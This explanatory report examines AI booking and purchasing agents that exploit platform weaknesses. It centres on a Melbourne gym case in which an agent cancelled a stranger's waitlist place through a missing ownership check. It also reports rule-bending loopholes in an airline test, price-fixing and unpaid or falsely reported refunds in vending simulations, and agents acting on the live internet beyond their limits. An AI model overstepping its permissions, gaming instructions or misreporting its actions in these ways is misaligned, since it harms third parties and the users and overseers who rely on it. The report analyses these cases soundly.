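# AI booking and purchasing agents that exploit platform weaknesses at other people's expense

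## What booking and purchasing agents do, and how booking platforms share out places

An AI booking or purchasing agent is an AI model that makes reservations or buys goods for a user, using tools such as a web browser or the user's own accounts. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a restaurant, an agent goes to the booking page, picks a time and reserves the table. Platforms are the services that accept the booking or sale, such as Resy for restaurant tables, an airline's site for flights, or a gym's booking software for classes. Most of these platforms were designed for people, who look at one page at a time and give up after a few tries.

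It makes little difference whether a person or an agent makes a booking unless there are too few places for everyone. In that case, a place the agent gets for its user is one that another customer goes without. That customer is a third party, meaning anyone affected who is neither the user nor the agent's maker. The venue and the platform can also be third parties.

### From request to confirmation

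Suppose a user asks an agent for a table for two on Saturday evening. The message goes to the model, which on its own produces only text. The software around the model, known as the harness, turns that text into action. It gives the model a list of tools, runs the tool the model picks, returns the result, and holds the agent's memory and permissions. The model requests the restaurant's booking page, the harness opens it in a browser and returns its contents, the model selects Saturday, and the cycle repeats until a confirmation appears or the model stops trying. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes the same simple design, a model in a loop with skills and tools, in agents that retailers and travel firms have built with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

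Commercial products add checks around the loop. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each copy of Muse, the company's personal agent, runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, with its own browser. A separate program on that computer, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. It asks the user before making a purchase and can then pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which issues a single-use card number. These details come from Meta's own description of its product.

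Finally, the platform's server records the booking and returns a confirmation, which the agent passes on to the user. Mistakes can still be present at this stage. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) warns that AI assistants can show a booking as confirmed while it is still pending, and repeats a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy.

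The page is only the visible part of a booking system. When a person presses "Reserve", her browser sends the server a short structured message with the restaurant, the time, the number of guests and a code that ties the request to her account. The server then accepts or refuses it. Programs send such requests through an interface called an API, often without using the page.

Some agents work only through a website's pages. OpenAI explained that its ChatGPT agent, an early product from 2025, used screenshots of a virtual browser window to navigate a site, then clicked buttons and filled in forms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now lists the product as no longer available. An agent with no other access to a site sees roughly what a person sees, so it can't select Saturday if the calendar has no button for that day.

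PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* lists a text browser, a terminal and direct API access among ChatGPT agent's tools. With a terminal, a model can in principle write its own request and fill in any values, including a date that the calendar never offered. Whether the request succeeds depends on what the server checks.

Newer products mix the two routes. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms, and adds that ChatGPT may use a connected app or plugin instead, or both. Since December 2025, Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has been able to read the network requests a page makes. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe this as a debugging feature for developers, but the requests also show which server address a page calls and what it sends there. Asianet Newsable's *META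 Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* reports that users can tell Muse to build its own API connectors to outside applications, though this is a market-news item and deserves less weight than a technical document.

Sending requests directly to a server is legitimate, and platforms publish APIs so that other programs can do it. It becomes a problem when a platform enforces a rule only on its web page, because direct requests bypass the page.

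### Posted rules, enforced rules and permission

A posted rule is a limit that the platform states or shows to users, while an enforced rule is one that the server checks before it accepts a request. In a shop, a sign reading "two per customer" is a posted rule, and a till that blocks the third item enforces it. The difference is harder to see online. A gym that lets members book at most seven days ahead may apply that limit only by leaving later dates off its online calendar. Members can't get past the limit on the page, so it looks enforced, but a direct request for the eighth day will go through if the server doesn't check the date.

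Authentication means checking who is making a request. Notebookcheck reports that since 25 August, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work has stopped at login pages and shown the user a form for her password and, if the site requires one, a two-factor code. OpenAI says the model never sees them. The signed-in session then stays open on OpenAI's computer, so the agent can continue to act as the user.

Authorisation means checking whether a user is allowed to take the action they request. For example, a customer who has signed in should be able to cancel her own reservation but not a stranger's. A server can authenticate customers correctly and still omit this check, and the Melbourne gym booking reported in August 2026 depended on such an omission.

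### How platforms share out scarce places

Most booking systems start with a first-come, first-served rule, which gives each place to the first valid request that reaches the server. This works well enough when people decide at different times, but when a hundred people want the same table at the same second, it rewards fast connections and quick clicking.

Booking windows tend to produce that situation. A venue with a window releases places a set time ahead, say seven days for a gym class or a month for a restaurant, and people who want a popular slot learn to try at the moment of release. Sun Moon Studio, a Michelin-starred restaurant in Oakland, California, has 12 seats and lists its tables several weeks ahead. A reporter whose test appeared in The Indian Express found that someone else immediately took every slot he tried for. He asked both Muse and dots, OpenAI's rival agent, to wait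 for a table to open up. Both failed repeatedly, until dots reached the confirmation screen for a table in late November. He advised readers to try the same with concert and sports tickets, sneakers and game consoles, since a bot might give them an edge. Repeatedly asking a server whether something has come free is called polling, and a program can do it all night.

A hold takes a place off sale for a few minutes while one customer enters her details and pays. Without it, two people could pay for the same place. But nobody else can book the place during those minutes, even if the customer leaves without paying.

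Once every place is taken, a waitlist decides who gets a cancelled one. Some platforms offer it to people in the order they joined, each with a deadline for answering, so speed matters little as long as they respond in time. Others alert the whole list at once and give the place to whoever answers first, so people compete on speed again.

Limits per customer, such as four tickets per order or one peak-hour class a day, spread places among more people. But platforms can only tell customers apart by things like accounts, payment cards or phone numbers, so someone with two accounts may count as two people.

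Some services sell priority. Lola, the travel agent backed by Booking.com, has paid plans at $5 and $25 a month, and Engadget lists priority access to events and Gold status for OpenTable reservations among their benefits. A few services allocate places by batch lottery, collecting requests over a period and drawing winners at random, so being faster doesn't improve the odds.

A venue can combine several of these methods. A gym might open booking for its classes seven days ahead, fill them first come, first served, allow each member one place per class and run a waitlist once a class is full. Its server may enforce all or only some of these rules, and a member cannot tell which by looking at the page.

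### Agents in use in late 2026

OpenClaw is a harness that people install on their own computers, where they give agents goals and leave them to work. It took off in January 2026 and, according to PCWorld's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT are done waiting for your prompts* (2026), set off the craze for personal AI assistants. What it can book depends on the accounts and tools its owner connects, so unlike a travel company's agent, it has no fixed catalogue.

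Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. It opened to adults in the United States and is free for ordinary use, with paid tiers up to $100 a month. Muse books events, hotels and flights, according to Engadget. Asianet Newsable reports that Muse also books cinema tickets and appointments, and that it works with services including Ticketmaster and OpenTable.

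OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* says they help with travel arrangements, meetings, budgeting and programming. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that they also book restaurant tables and connect to more than 4,000 apps. The reporter who tried to get the Oakland table paid $100 a month for the subscription that includes dots.

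Booking.com's Lola had also launched by the same date. It reserves hotels, restaurants, events, activities and whole trips, and it searches live prices and availability. Its launch partners include the ticket seller SeatGeek and the tour marketplace GetYourGuide, alongside Booking's own brands, including OpenTable, KAYAK and Priceline. A platform that has agreed to an agent's access can set the terms, but Muse and dots have their own browsers and can also visit sites that have made no such agreement.

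Anthropic opened a research preview of Duet on 21 October 2026 to subscribers on its Pro and Max plans. They had to be in the United States and join a waitlist, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. Duet can buy things through Link or Shop Pay, the wallet of the e-commerce company Shopify, but the user has to approve each purchase, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. Anthropic designed Duet for professionals and small businesses and concedes that it is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets.

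### How much people use them, and how well they work

Many people have tried these products. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, and Meta later reported more than 10 million users, though very few of them seem to be ordering through it.

AI agents booked four Uber rides and placed 500 Uber Eats orders in the week of Halloween, one of the company's busiest of the year. etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026), a German trade report that relays the figures from TechCrunch, compares them with a total of about 320 million rides and orders across the two services, so agents accounted for between one and two in every million. (TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* mistakenly gives the 320 million as car rides alone.) Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, attributed the low use to how little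 time agents could save, since booking a ride in the app takes about 50 seconds and reordering a favourite meal about 90.

Other companies also report few orders or bookings from agents. The delivery service DoorDash has had several hundred orders in total from outside agents, while its app handles nearly a billion a quarter, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. Airbnb takes close to half a million bookings a day, and TechRadar paraphrased its chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that the agents' share is "negligible". Shopify first saw agents complete purchases for customers in the third quarter of 2026, and its president called the volume small but growing. Distrust may partly explain the low numbers. In a survey by the travel company Expedia, two thirds of travellers said they would not leave a purchase or booking to a bot, and 8% said they would be comfortable with one completing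 the transaction.

These counts could be somewhat low, though only an enormous undercount would change the conclusion. An agent that uses an ordinary browser under its user's login may look to the platform much like the user, and the press accounts don't describe how the companies told agents from users.

Shopping agents vary widely in reliability. The card company Visa ran a simulation in which 22 agents shopped for a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device. Rzeczpospolita, citing Fortune, reports that they completed the task correctly 57% of the time on average, with the best reaching 82% and the worst staying below 29%. The simulation tested ordinary shopping and did not include customers competing for the last item.

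Uber rides and takeaway meals are a poor guide to scarce places, because customers don't have to wait for a chance to order them and one more order takes nothing from the next customer. An agent's ability to keep checking is most useful where places are few and go within seconds, and no company has published a count of agent bookings for such places. Agents could make a tiny share of all bookings and still take a large share of the tables at a restaurant with 12 seats.

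## The Melbourne gym case and the missing ownership check

The best-documented claim that an agent took a scarce place from a stranger concerns a gym class. On 10 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News published an interview with a man who gave only his first name, Andrew. He said his AI agent had got around his gym's booking limit and then removed another member from a waitlist to move him up. The man, Andrew Bird, had written about some of the same events months earlier in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post on the website of the AI company Affinda. He used them to argue that people underestimate what agents can find.

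### The events as Bird told them

Popular classes at Bird's gym fill up fast, and he was tired of refreshing the page. He set up an agent in OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and asked it to book morning classes. According to ABC's story, as quoted in security technologist Bruce Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent reported within minutes that it could book him into classes several weeks ahead, well past the gym's limit.

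Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that the API had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations. It had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", the cancellation had gone through, and Bird was now third.

The agent ran what it called a test on the gym's live system, and a real member lost her place because of it. Bird had asked only whether the move was possible. The agent could have described the flaw and left the decision to him.

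Readers of Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* disagreed about how far Bird's question had invited the result. One said that asking to move up a waitlist amounts to asking the agent to bump somebody. Another compared it to phoning the gym to ask if there's anything the staff can do, which usually ends with the staff saying no. Bird's account fits the second reading, since he says he was alarmed and told the agent to undo the change.

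The agent tried to put the removed member back on the waitlist but got an error, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. In its reply, reported in Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), the agent said she would have to rejoin the waitlist herself, at the back. It also apologized and said it should have used a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing on the server.

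Bird then had the agent draft a message to the software supplier explaining the flaw and suggesting fixes. He noted in his post that he had to tell the agent to write it. The other member has not been identified. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* points out that nothing in the account suggests anyone told her why her place had disappeared.

### A limit on the page and a cancellation without an owner

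If Bird's account is right, the booking software had two separate weaknesses. One was that the server accepted bookings for dates past the limit shown to members. An agent exploiting this uses only its user's account and creates only its user's booking. Other members lose out because the place is taken before their booking window opens.

The cancellation involved a missing ownership check, a flaw in which the server does not verify that a record belongs to the person changing it. Booking software commonly stores each reservation or waitlist place as a numbered record. Suppose record 701 is for a member named Alice, who is first on the waitlist for Thursday's class. When Alice gives up her place, her browser sends the server a request to cancel record 701.

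A secure server authenticates her, then looks up record 701 and confirms that it is hers before cancelling it. A server without this ownership check will cancel record 701 for any signed-in member who asks. Security engineers call this flaw broken object level authorisation, where the "object" is the individual record. Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, describes this flaw in the gym's API, where one account could affect another member's reservation without a proper check.

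With invented names and numbers for everyone except Bird, the waitlist changes like this when the server cancels record 701:

| Waitlist place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 701, Alice | Record 702, Ben |
| 2 | Record 702, Ben | Record 703, Chloe |
| 3 | Record 703, Chloe | Record 704, Bird |
| 4 | Record 704, Bird | Empty |

Ben and Chloe each gained a place too. Cancelling any one of the three records ahead of Bird would have moved him up one place, and the agent picked the member with the most to lose, since she was next in line for a free spot. If she rejoined, she would be behind Bird. Getting him to the top would have taken three cancellations. The agent's message ended by saying that he had moved from fourth to third "already", which suggests that more cancellations could have followed.

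An agent can exploit a missing ownership check without impersonating anyone, because it can sign in as its own user and the server will still accept the request. One commenter on Schneier's blog doubted the story because they thought the gym would have had to let the bot pose as whoever it wanted. The commenter also inferred that the gym must have exposed its full waitlist, which is closer to the truth. The agent had to be able to tell which record was first, so the server must have revealed at least something about other members' places.

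The flaw also explains why the agent could use Bird's account to remove Alice but not to restore her. According to PhoneArena, only the command for cancelling a reservation lacked an authorisation check, while the commands for making a reservation and joining a waitlist had one. This is consistent with Bird's post, in which he wrote that the agent's email had compared the broken commands with others that enforced authorisation correctly.

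An ownership check would not have protected the booking window, because the command for creating a reservation apparently did confirm whose booking it was and still accepted a date that the gym's calendar didn't offer. A server has to check the date and the owner separately.

### How much of it is confirmed

Everything known about the events comes from Bird. ABC's story is based on an interview with him, and most other articles retell ABC's, so they add little evidence. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists two reports, the ABC story and Bird's own post. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* places the gym in Melbourne, but it is an AI-generated summary of press articles and no more independent than they are.

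Neither the gym nor the software supplier has publicly confirmed the account. The supplier declined to discuss "specific security matters", which doesn't show whether the flaw exists. Anthropic didn't comment either. Jungco reports that the company didn't respond to ABC, while Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that it declined to comment.

ABC published an image of the chat, which is the best evidence apart from Bird's word. But the chat shows only what the agent reported, and such reports can be wrong. The supplier's server logs would show whether a member lost her place.

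Bird also has a commercial interest in the subject. He told ABC that he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found that the most upvoted comment in a Reddit thread dismissed his claims for that reason. In his post, he argues that agents are worth the broad permissions they need. However, he never says in the post that the agent removed anyone, which is the most striking event in the story and one that someone inventing it for publicity would probably have included.

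Bird has since deleted the post, though an archived copy survives. It differs from the August reports in several places:

| Detail | Bird's post | Reports of the ABC interview |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | "A bot" that he built, with no mention of OpenClaw | OpenClaw |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude, often with no version |
| Booking ahead | Months past the limit | Weeks in some reports, months in others |
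| Other members' places | The bot could cancel them | The agent cancelled one |
| Waitlist | No positions | Bird went from fourth to third |
| Undoing the change | No mention | The agent tried and failed |
| Email to the supplier | Drafted at Bird's request | Written and sent at his request, according to Information Age |

Some of these differences are easy to reconcile. Someone who sets up an agent in OpenClaw may well call it a bot he built. ABC used both "months" and "several weeks", as a commenter on Schneier's blog noticed. The missing model name matters a little more. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories usually reject such behaviour, and said nobody had specified which model Bird used. The post does specify it, but one case isn't enough to test his claim about what models usually do.

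The most serious change is from "could cancel" to "cancelled". Bird may have left the cancellation out in April because it embarrassed him, or because interfering with a stranger's booking might be an offence. The story may also have become exaggerated by August. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. It is also unclear whether the agent made the early bookings. Cyber Daily reports that it had already booked classes weeks ahead, but in the passage Schneier quotes, it only finds a way to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes an offer to Bird, which he might have declined.

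Bird told the BBC that he was unavailable for an interview, and he did not explain why he had deleted the post. Forum readers reported that Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, rated the post as AI-generated. Its developer claims 99.98% accuracy. Indicator reports that a recent working paper found Pangram and other commercial detectors far better than earlier ones, though they remain divisive. Even a correct rating would not show that the events were invented, since people also use AI to write about things that happened. But it would make the post's exact wording, including the word "could", a weaker guide to what Bird meant.

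It is reasonable to believe that the agent found the flaws. A server that doesn't check ownership will accept the wrong person's request without any sophisticated attack, and agents have done harder things. Shortly before ABC's story, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. The removal of a particular member is less certain, because it depends on Bird's interview and the chat he supplied.

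### Errors in the retellings

Several outlets reported a better result for Bird than he claimed. Reed (2026), in *Andrew Bird’s OpenClaw Booking Hack Reached No. 1 Waitlist Spot*, put him at the top of the list, and IBTimes UK wrote that the agent took the first member's slot for him. The Russian television channel TVC reported in *ИИ впервые устроил хакерскую атаку в Австралии* that he moved from fourth to first. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN wrote in *ШІ зламав сайт спортзалу і скасував чуже бронювання, щоб записати свого власника* that he got onto the list he wanted without waiting. All four accounts conflict with the agent's message, which put him third.

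Tom's Hardware made a different mistake, reporting that the agent had removed a participant from the class, although the message it quotes refers to a waitlist. The distinction affects how much the other member lost, since the person at the top of a waitlist has a good chance of a place but doesn't yet have one. IBTimes UK ends its story by saying that Bird got his class. He may have got into a class, but third place on a waitlist doesn't establish that.

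Accounts also differ on the date. The AI Incident Database gives 30 April 2026. But Bird wrote his post in the week that Anthropic announced its AI model Mythos, and he said he had built the gym bot recently. By 30 April the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, was already summarising an independent British assessment of Mythos. The gym events must therefore have happened before the database's date, which may stand for the month as a whole.

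Readers of the August coverage could easily think the events happened that month. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) described the case as having exposed the dangers of agents "over the weekend" and did not mention that the events were months old. The delay probably helped the story spread, because by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the gym case was an everyday example of the same problem.

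### The Australian Signals Directorate's notice

On 11 August, the day after ABC's story, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case. Citing ABC, it said that an AI assistant had reserved classes beyond the permitted time and had removed another customer from a waiting list, which the assistant couldn't reverse. The agency did not claim to have examined the booking system or spoken to the supplier. By contrast, it wrote in July that it "is aware of" the testing in which OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The gym notice therefore shows that the agency took ABC's report seriously, but doesn't corroborate it.

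The Directorate classed the agent's behaviour as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, two risks described in its existing guidance on agents. It also used the term specification gaming, which means finding a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the conditions that make such behaviour more likely. Bird's account includes both, as he asked an open-ended question about the waitlist and the server's checks were missing.

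The agent harmed the customer it removed without completing Bird's task. Bird had asked about the top of the list, and the agent moved him up one place. The Directorate was therefore too generous to the agent when it wrote that removing the customer "achieved the task the user requested" in an unintended way.

ABC's headline called the incident the first known Australian autonomous cyber attack, and other outlets repeated the phrase, but the notice does not call it a cyber attack. AUSCERT, an Australian cyber-security response organisation, wrote more cautiously in its *Week in review* (2026) that it "is believed to be" the first known case. IBTimes UK found that no Australian regulator or police force had publicly called it an attack, and that nobody had reported any charges.

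The Directorate told people to keep agents to low-risk tasks. It also advised organisations that develop software to scan it for vulnerabilities and to use "appropriate authentication processes". A scan might have found the gym's flaw, but stronger authentication would not have fixed it, because Bird was a genuine member and an agent using his account could pass any identity check he could. The server needed to check that the place was his before cancelling it.

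## Why an agent uses a weakness it finds

A missing ownership check lets an agent cancel a stranger's place, but doesn't explain why the agent would do so. A person who found the same flaw might ignore it or tell the gym. An agent that exploits it may be engaged in specification gaming, the kind of unintended shortcut to a goal that the Australian Signals Directorate described in its notice. The stated goal is usually a place in the class. The user also expects the agent not to take someone else's place, but rarely thinks to say so.

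Specification gaming describes an outcome that several mistakes can produce. An agent may ignore the harm to other people. Or it may consider that harm but misjudge what its user wants, what the platform permits or whether its actions have real effects. Its training may also have rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means. More than one of these can contribute to the same booking.

### A goal that counts only the booking

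Suppose an agent gives each of its options a score:

score = chance of success − *w* × harm to others

Here *w* is the weight the agent gives to other people's losses. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the agent's user is on a waitlist. Waiting has a 0.2 chance of success and harms nobody, so it scores 0.2. Removing a stranger from the list raises the chance to 0.3 but causes a harm of 1, so it scores 0.3 − *w*. The agent removes the stranger unless *w* exceeds 0.1.

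An agent with a *w* of zero ignores the stranger completely, while one with a *w* of 0.05 counts her loss but still removes her, because ten extra percentage points are worth more to it. An agent that cares slightly about other people therefore makes the same harmful request as one that is indifferent to them.

When places are scarce, an agent needs a higher *w* to leave the stranger's booking alone. If the class is so popular that waiting works only 2% of the time, and removing the stranger still works 30% of the time, the agent removes her unless *w* exceeds 0.28. An agent with a *w* of 0.2 would wait in the first case, where places are easier to get, but cancel her place in this one, so testing it on easy bookings would not reveal the problem.

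The agent's estimate of the harm matters too. If it mistakes a real person's record for dummy data, it sets the harm at zero, and no value of *w* protects that person.

Language models don't normally do this calculation before acting, so the formula only describes a pattern in their choices. It also assumes that an agent would take any option if the expected gain were large enough. A flat ban on touching other people's bookings would rule out removing them, whatever the odds.

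### A question taken as an order

Nearly everyone who asks a booking agent "Could you get me into the Thursday class?" wants the agent to book the class, so developers have good reason to build agents that treat such questions as requests.

"Could I move up the waitlist?" has the same form but is much less clear. The user may want to know how the list works, or she may hope the agent will try to move her up. Bird's question was ambiguous in this way.

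A human assistant would usually decide by considering what the action involves. If moving up means ticking a box to accept late notice of a free place, she can tick it. If it means cancelling someone else's place, the user is much less likely to have meant that, and asking takes only one message. An agent that treats both cases the same way has misjudged what its user wants, even if it gives plenty of weight to other people's losses.

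### An accepted request and a test on live records

When an agent sends a request, the server's response is often the agent's only evidence about what it may do. This evidence is good most of the time, because sites usually have a reason for refusing a booking and usually mean to offer the bookings they accept. An agent can therefore learn from ordinary errands that any request the server accepts is allowed. But acceptance shows only that no check stopped the request, so it isn't evidence of permission when the server is missing a check.

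Models sometimes make a similar inference when written rules don't mention something. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, includes some of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning as it decided whether to coordinate prices with a competitor in a simulation. The model noted that its instructions did not flag this as against the rules, called it a business strategy and went ahead, raising its prices for core drinks by about 34%.

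Testing on live records is a separate mistake. Programmers constantly find out whether something works by trying it, which is harmless on a practice copy of a system. A gym member's account connects to the real system, so the test itself causes the harm.

A security tester can avoid cancelling a stranger's booking by using two accounts of her own, signing in with one and trying to cancel a booking made with the other. If the cancellation succeeds, only she loses a place. An agent with only its user's account can't run this test. It can read the page's code, notice that nothing seems to tie a cancellation to the booking's owner, and report its suspicion. It would need a second account or the supplier's help to confirm it.

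### The airline that did not allow changes

The clearest published example of an agent working around a booking rule comes from a customer service test. τ²-bench, an evaluation from the company Sierra, has a model handle requests from simulated customers. The model must follow a written policy and can look up and change records through an API. In the airline part, the policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, so the test's designers expected the model to refuse when a customer asked for one.

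Anthropic ran the test on Claude Opus 4.5 and described the results in the model's system card, a technical report published in November 2025. Opus 4.5 found two ways to give customers what they wanted. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one for the desired date, which the model reasoned was not a "modification". The other was to upgrade the passenger from basic economy, which the policy allowed, and then change the flight, which the policy allowed for the higher class. In some versions of this plan, the model then moved the passenger back down.

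The grading counted these solutions as failures. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. Anthropic then corrected the tasks and the grading, including the treatment of loopholes, and Opus 4.5's score rose to 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5's to 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other errors, so Opus 4.5's gain of nearly 18 points doesn't measure how often it used the loopholes.

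Anthropic's launch announcement, as quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), calls the cabin upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)". But the system card says the upgrade led to an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent".

There is a fair case for calling the upgrade good service. The airline sells upgrades, the passenger pays the difference, and an experienced check-in clerk might well suggest the same thing. Downgrading afterwards is harder to defend. A passenger who keeps the better cabin has bought something the airline offers, but one who gives it up minutes later for a refund gets a changeable ticket at the price of one that can't be changed. Cancelling and rebooking is even harder to defend, because the argument for it depends on one word and the customer ends up with exactly the change the policy ruled out.

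The agent's employer also matters, because this agent worked for the airline. A traveller's own agent can reasonably look for any combination of purchases that the airline will sell. The airline's service agent is supposed to apply the airline's policy, so it fails the company that deployed it when it helps a customer get around that policy. In the gym case, the agent served its user at a stranger's expense, whereas no other passenger stood to lose a booking in the airline test. That test measured whether a model follows the intent of its instructions.

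The model's reasoning suggests a motive beyond finishing the task. When one simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote, "This is heartbreaking." Anthropic concluded that empathy appeared to drive the behaviour. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its actions, but if Anthropic is right, kindness to the user can also lead a model to bend rules. That kindness would do little to protect someone on a waitlist who never appears in the conversation.

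Anthropic then rewrote the policy to say that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a change, direct or indirect, and the behaviour stopped. At least in this test, the model broke the intent of the rule because the wording allowed it.

### Unpaid refunds and price-fixing

Vending-Bench tests what a model does when its score depends only on money. In its second version, the model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, buying stock, setting prices and answering customers. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A competitive version, the Arena, puts several models in the same market and lets them email and trade with one another.

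When an agent runs a vending machine business, each refund lowers its final balance. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to a refund and then didn't pay it because every dollar counted. It also coordinated prices with a rival. Andon Labs found the same kinds of conduct in Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including false claims that they had paid refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found no case of it lying about refunds.

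The next model reversed some of that improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's own business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. Fable 5 also had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

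Fable 5 knew the rule it broke. Early in one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". This suggests that agents can harm others even when they understand ordinary standards. In terms of the earlier formula, the model recognised the harm but gave it too little weight.

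When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually wrote that collusion was risky and probably against the rules, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that holds back because it might be caught has little reason to do so on a booking server that accepts every request.

Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs of the Arena simulation in July, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which relays Andon Labs' results. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and carried no clear penalty. Models could report misconduct to the simulation's management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nothing happened.

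Competition did not force the models that behaved worst to act as they did. GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena with about $7,400 despite paying refunds, which cost it about $109 a run if they were spread over the same six runs. Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000. TechRepublic presents a record balance of $11,182 as the reward for Opus 5's conduct, but the Japanese site TechFeed gives that figure as the average when Opus 5 ran the business alone. Fable 5 had also lost in the Arena, to Opus 4.8 and to GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude.

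People disagree about how well these results predict a model's behaviour elsewhere. In at least some runs, the model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and bluffing at poker does not make someone a liar in daily life. Models also often noticed that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. But a model that keeps to its standards only when it believes the customers are real could break them with real customers if it is mistaken. A waitlist on a real server is just a list of numbered records, so an agent has to work out that they represent people.

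### What training rewards

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a booking task, the simplest grader checks whether the user's name is on the class list at the end. It gives full marks both to an agent that waited for a cancellation and to an agent that caused one. If the second method works more often, training makes the agent more likely to use it.

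Andon Labs attributes Fable 5's conduct to training, writing that models want to behave badly if their training environment rewards it. This is plausible, but the company tests finished models and offered no data on how Anthropic trained this one. To establish the cause, someone would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that ignores harm to others and the other with a grader that penalises it, and compare their behaviour on new tasks.

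The published results fit the explanation only partly. Opus 4.5 kept using the airline loopholes across several saved versions of the model, which rules out a quirk of one version. But the τ²-bench grader marked those loopholes as failures, so the habit came from somewhere else. The improvement in Opus 4.8 suggests that changes between models can reduce deception, though it's unclear which change did so. Opus 4.8 also made less money than earlier models. Memory trouble, rather than honesty, seems to be part of the reason, since the model earned much more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort and it filled its memory less often.

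Developers can't simply train agents not to persist, because users want persistence. Axios discussed the gym case alongside Anthropic's announcement that Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas, with a human overseer who mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Failed attempts in mathematics don't affect anyone else, but an agent that tries 650 ways into a full gym class is trying them on a system that other people use.

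### Security tests on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen this persistence affect real people. In July 2026, it gave agents a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

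Most of the 19 actions were not independent, because they came from one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. He refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI attributes the conduct mainly to agents pursuing a hard goal persistently. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. Scarcity has a similar effect in the waitlist example, where a poor honest option makes a harmful one more attractive. But other agents went outside their limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so difficulty can't be the whole cause.

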